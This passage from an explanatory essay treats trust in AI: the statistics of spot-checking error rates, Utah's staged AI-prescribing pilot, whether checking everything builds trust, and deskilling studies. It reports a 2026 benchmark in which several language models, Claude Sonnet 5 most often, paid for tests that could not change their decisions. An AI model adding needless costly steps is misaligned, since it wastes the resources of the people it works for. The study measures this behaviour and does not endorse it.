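Distrust could spread too, under narrower conditions. When people adopted the opinions of those around them and the best-connected people started out sceptical, average trust settled at 0.455 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.530 when connections were unrelated to initial trust. When people learned from one another's results instead, even extremely trusting people with many connections barely moved the average. Staff who share what happened when they used an AI should therefore be less prone to inherited distrust than staff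 who share only opinions.

In the simulation, populations that started with low trust reached the same outcome as those that started with high trust, so first impressions did not lock in. One likely reason is that Biswas's simulated people choose partly at random. If one of two options looks worse by 0.3, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1, they still pick it about one time in 20. Over 100 tasks, even a sceptic would therefore try the AI about five times, while a person who strictly rejects all AI advice would never try it.

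Biswas also compared remedies. Letting people see others verify brought checking up to 100 percent, while making checks easier raised it only from 4 to 12 percent. But this result depends heavily on Biswas's assumption that seeing others check influences people more than three times as strongly as seeing others use AI without checking. It remains a hypothesis to test in a workplace experiment. In the maze experiments, which involved real people, easier checks did reduce overreliance.

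### How many clean checks it takes

Someone testing an AI needs to know how much a good result proves. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when e is about 3/n. After n checks without an error, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate is therefore about 3/n.

| Checks without an error | Error rate is probably below | Time at 5 minutes each | Time at 40 minutes each |
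|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes | 7 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 2.5 hours | 20 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 8 hours | 67 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours | 200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours | 2,000 hours |

(For ten checks, the shortcut gives 30 percent, slightly more than the exact figure.)

To support a claim that the error rate is under 1 percent, you need 300 checks with no errors, and a single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. Spot checks save effort, but only a great many of them can establish that errors are very rare.

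The calculation assumes that a check finds every error. If checks find only a share d of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(nd). After 300 clean checks, that limit is 2 percent if checks catch half the errors and 10 percent if they catch a tenth.

Many decisions need much less proof. The taxpayer with the forty-minute check should accept her chatbot's answers if it is wrong less than 17 percent of the time, and 17 perfect checks that find no errors are enough to support that. But a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time has only a 42 percent chance of answering 17 questions without an error. If she insists on a spotless record, she will reject such a chatbot more often than not, even though she should use it. She would do better to run a longer trial and allow a few errors.

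When a new version of the model comes out, her old checks count for less. They still provide some evidence, because successive versions usually resemble each other, but she has to decide how much. If she counts each old check as a tenth of a new one, 300 clean checks shrink to 30, and the limit rises from 1 to 10 percent. Moving to a different kind of question has a similar effect. At five questions a year, she would need sixty years to collect 300 checks on her own, but sixty people who pooled their results could do it in one.

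### When a trial is not worth its price

A trial, like a single check, is worth running only if some result would change what the person does, and if that change would be valuable enough to justify the trial. Suppose a clinic will use an AI only if its error rate is below 0.1 percent, and it can check only 100 answers. If all 100 were correct, the result would support an error rate "under 3 percent", so the clinic would still refuse to use the AI. It would also refuse if the trial found any errors. Since the trial can't affect the decision, the clinic should run a much larger one, find someone else's data or skip the trial.

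In October 2026, Chu and Huang gave seven language models 74 problems about whether to test an imperfect partner before working with it (*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, 2026). The problems included all the costs and probabilities, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly. Testing was worthwhile in 42 problems and not in the other 32. In 17 of those 32, even a free test would not have helped, because neither available test could lower later costs.

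Six of the seven models often bought tests they didn't need. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 problems and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one problem, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected later loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42. GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no errors across the whole benchmark, so the problems were solvable.

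Chu and Huang also found 15 problems in which the cheapest first step was a mistake because it taught the model too little. In one, a model could rely on one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but if the trip succeeded, the model couldn't tell which adviser had been right. Relying on one adviser gave a clear result and a lower expected total cost over three rounds (8.681 against 9.282). Sonnet 5 chose the cheapest first step in 14 of the 15 problems, even though it readily paid for explicit tests.

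These are artificial problems for language models, and people may behave differently. But the route problem shows a hidden drawback of protective measures. A firm that has two people redo everything its AI produces, and files only their version, is well protected from errors but learns nothing about the AI unless somebody compares their version with the AI's.

### Staged distrust in Utah

Institutions can build this learning into a rule by starting with strict distrust and relaxing it as evidence comes in. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI made by Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI serves only adults, doesn't treat severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

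ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review only a sample, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a human. The sample is weekly according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but 10 percent of prescriptions each month according to ABC News.

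To move to the next stage, the company must reach 95 percent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. The first stage is blanket checking, but unlike most bans on AI material, it has a stated test for when it can end.

The table shows how likely the pilot is to miss a serious harm altogether, assuming each patient gets one prescription and harms become apparent promptly.

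| True rate of serious harm | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 1% |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

Five hundred patients without a serious harm would support the claim that such harm happens to fewer than about 0.6 percent of patients. A sample that size is enough to expose a system that often makes dangerous choices, but not one that harms one patient in a thousand. To show that serious harm happens to fewer than one patient in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 patients without one. The ban on oral drugs and severe cases therefore probably does more to prevent rare harms than the reviews do.

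The AI can also meet or miss the agreement target by chance. If physicians would agree with 92 percent of its prescriptions in the long run, the AI has an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If they would agree with 96 percent, about the level the company reports from earlier cases, the AI has a 21 percent chance of falling short.

Results also depend on what counts as agreement. In an older Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians at first agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, and that the figure rose to 97 percent after a second physician looked at the disputed cases. The AI would therefore miss a 95 percent target by the first measure but meet it by the second. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state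 has started an independent review.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that pilots of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous. The objection has some merit, because physicians review a smaller share of cases just as the number of patients grows. Suppose Nolla's AI writes 100 prescriptions a week during the roughly 40 weeks that could remain for the last stage. Physicians would review 400 of the 4,000, and finding no errors in those or the 500 earlier cases would support an error rate below about 0.33 percent. The same result from reviewing all 4,000 would lower that limit to about 0.07 percent. But physicians see every reported side effect, so the sample matters mainly for errors that patients don't notice, such as prescribing a cream that doesn't help them.

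Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for physical harm in its terms of service. It also limits the pilot to twelve months, so the state has to decide again in 2027 if the service is to continue. An expiry date would suit bans too, including the one Stack Overflow called temporary.

### Whether constant checking breeds trust

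Rowe argues, in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, that a rule to check everything will make users less sceptical, though some people defend the rule because they expect the opposite. As models improve, the remaining mistakes are rare and hard to spot, so students who check find nothing and become more trusting, instead of finding mistakes and learning to be wary as their teachers hope. The habit of checking also fades because the effort goes unrewarded.

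Rowe offers no data, but the prediction fits what programmers and law students reported about how visible mistakes kept them checking.

A student who thoroughly checks 300 answers and finds no errors should trust the system more. She would be wrong to trust it as much after checks that were very unlikely to catch errors. If she skims the 300 answers and would notice only one in ten of any errors, finding none is evidence only that the error rate is under 10 percent, though she may feel as confident as if she had looked up every source.

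A teacher or employer can estimate how many errors checkers miss by planting some. If a firm puts 20 false citations into AI drafts and its staff catch 12, their detection rate is about 60 percent, and 300 checks that find no errors support an error rate under 1.7 percent. Finding planted errors should also help people keep up the habit of checking. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the measured detection rate will be too high. Rowe's remedy is to teach students which claims they can check independently and which they can accept only because of their source.

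### Whether distrust preserves the skill to check

A person who rejects AI advice keeps practising the work herself, and she may need that practice to recognise the AI's mistakes later. This is probably the best argument for continuing to distrust an AI after it has proved reliable.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest medical evidence in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so the decline, if real, wasn't caused by beginners failing to learn. But the researchers didn't assign patients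 or doctors at random, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a person needs to check what an AI has written. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write all the code. The experiment measured learning over a short session, so it can't show what happens over years.

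If the taxpayer loses skill, she becomes less accurate when working alone and catches fewer of the chatbot's errors when she checks. If her own accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent, a question she had to answer without the chatbot would lose her 80 minutes on average instead of 50. She wouldn't notice the loss of skill while the chatbot was working well, but it would show when the chatbot was unavailable, or when a new version was worse and she could no longer tell.

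This is a reason to do some of the work unaided, but rarely a reason to do all of it. If her chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, doing every question alone to stay in practice would take her 35 more minutes per question (50 instead of 15), while doing one in ten alone would add an average of 3.5 minutes. Neither study tested how much practice is enough, and surgeons presumably need more than taxpayers. But a student who has yet to learn the work may need to do most of it herself at first.

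If the taxpayer picks at random which questions to answer without the chatbot, and asks it the same questions afterwards, she also regularly tests whether it is still as good as she thinks.
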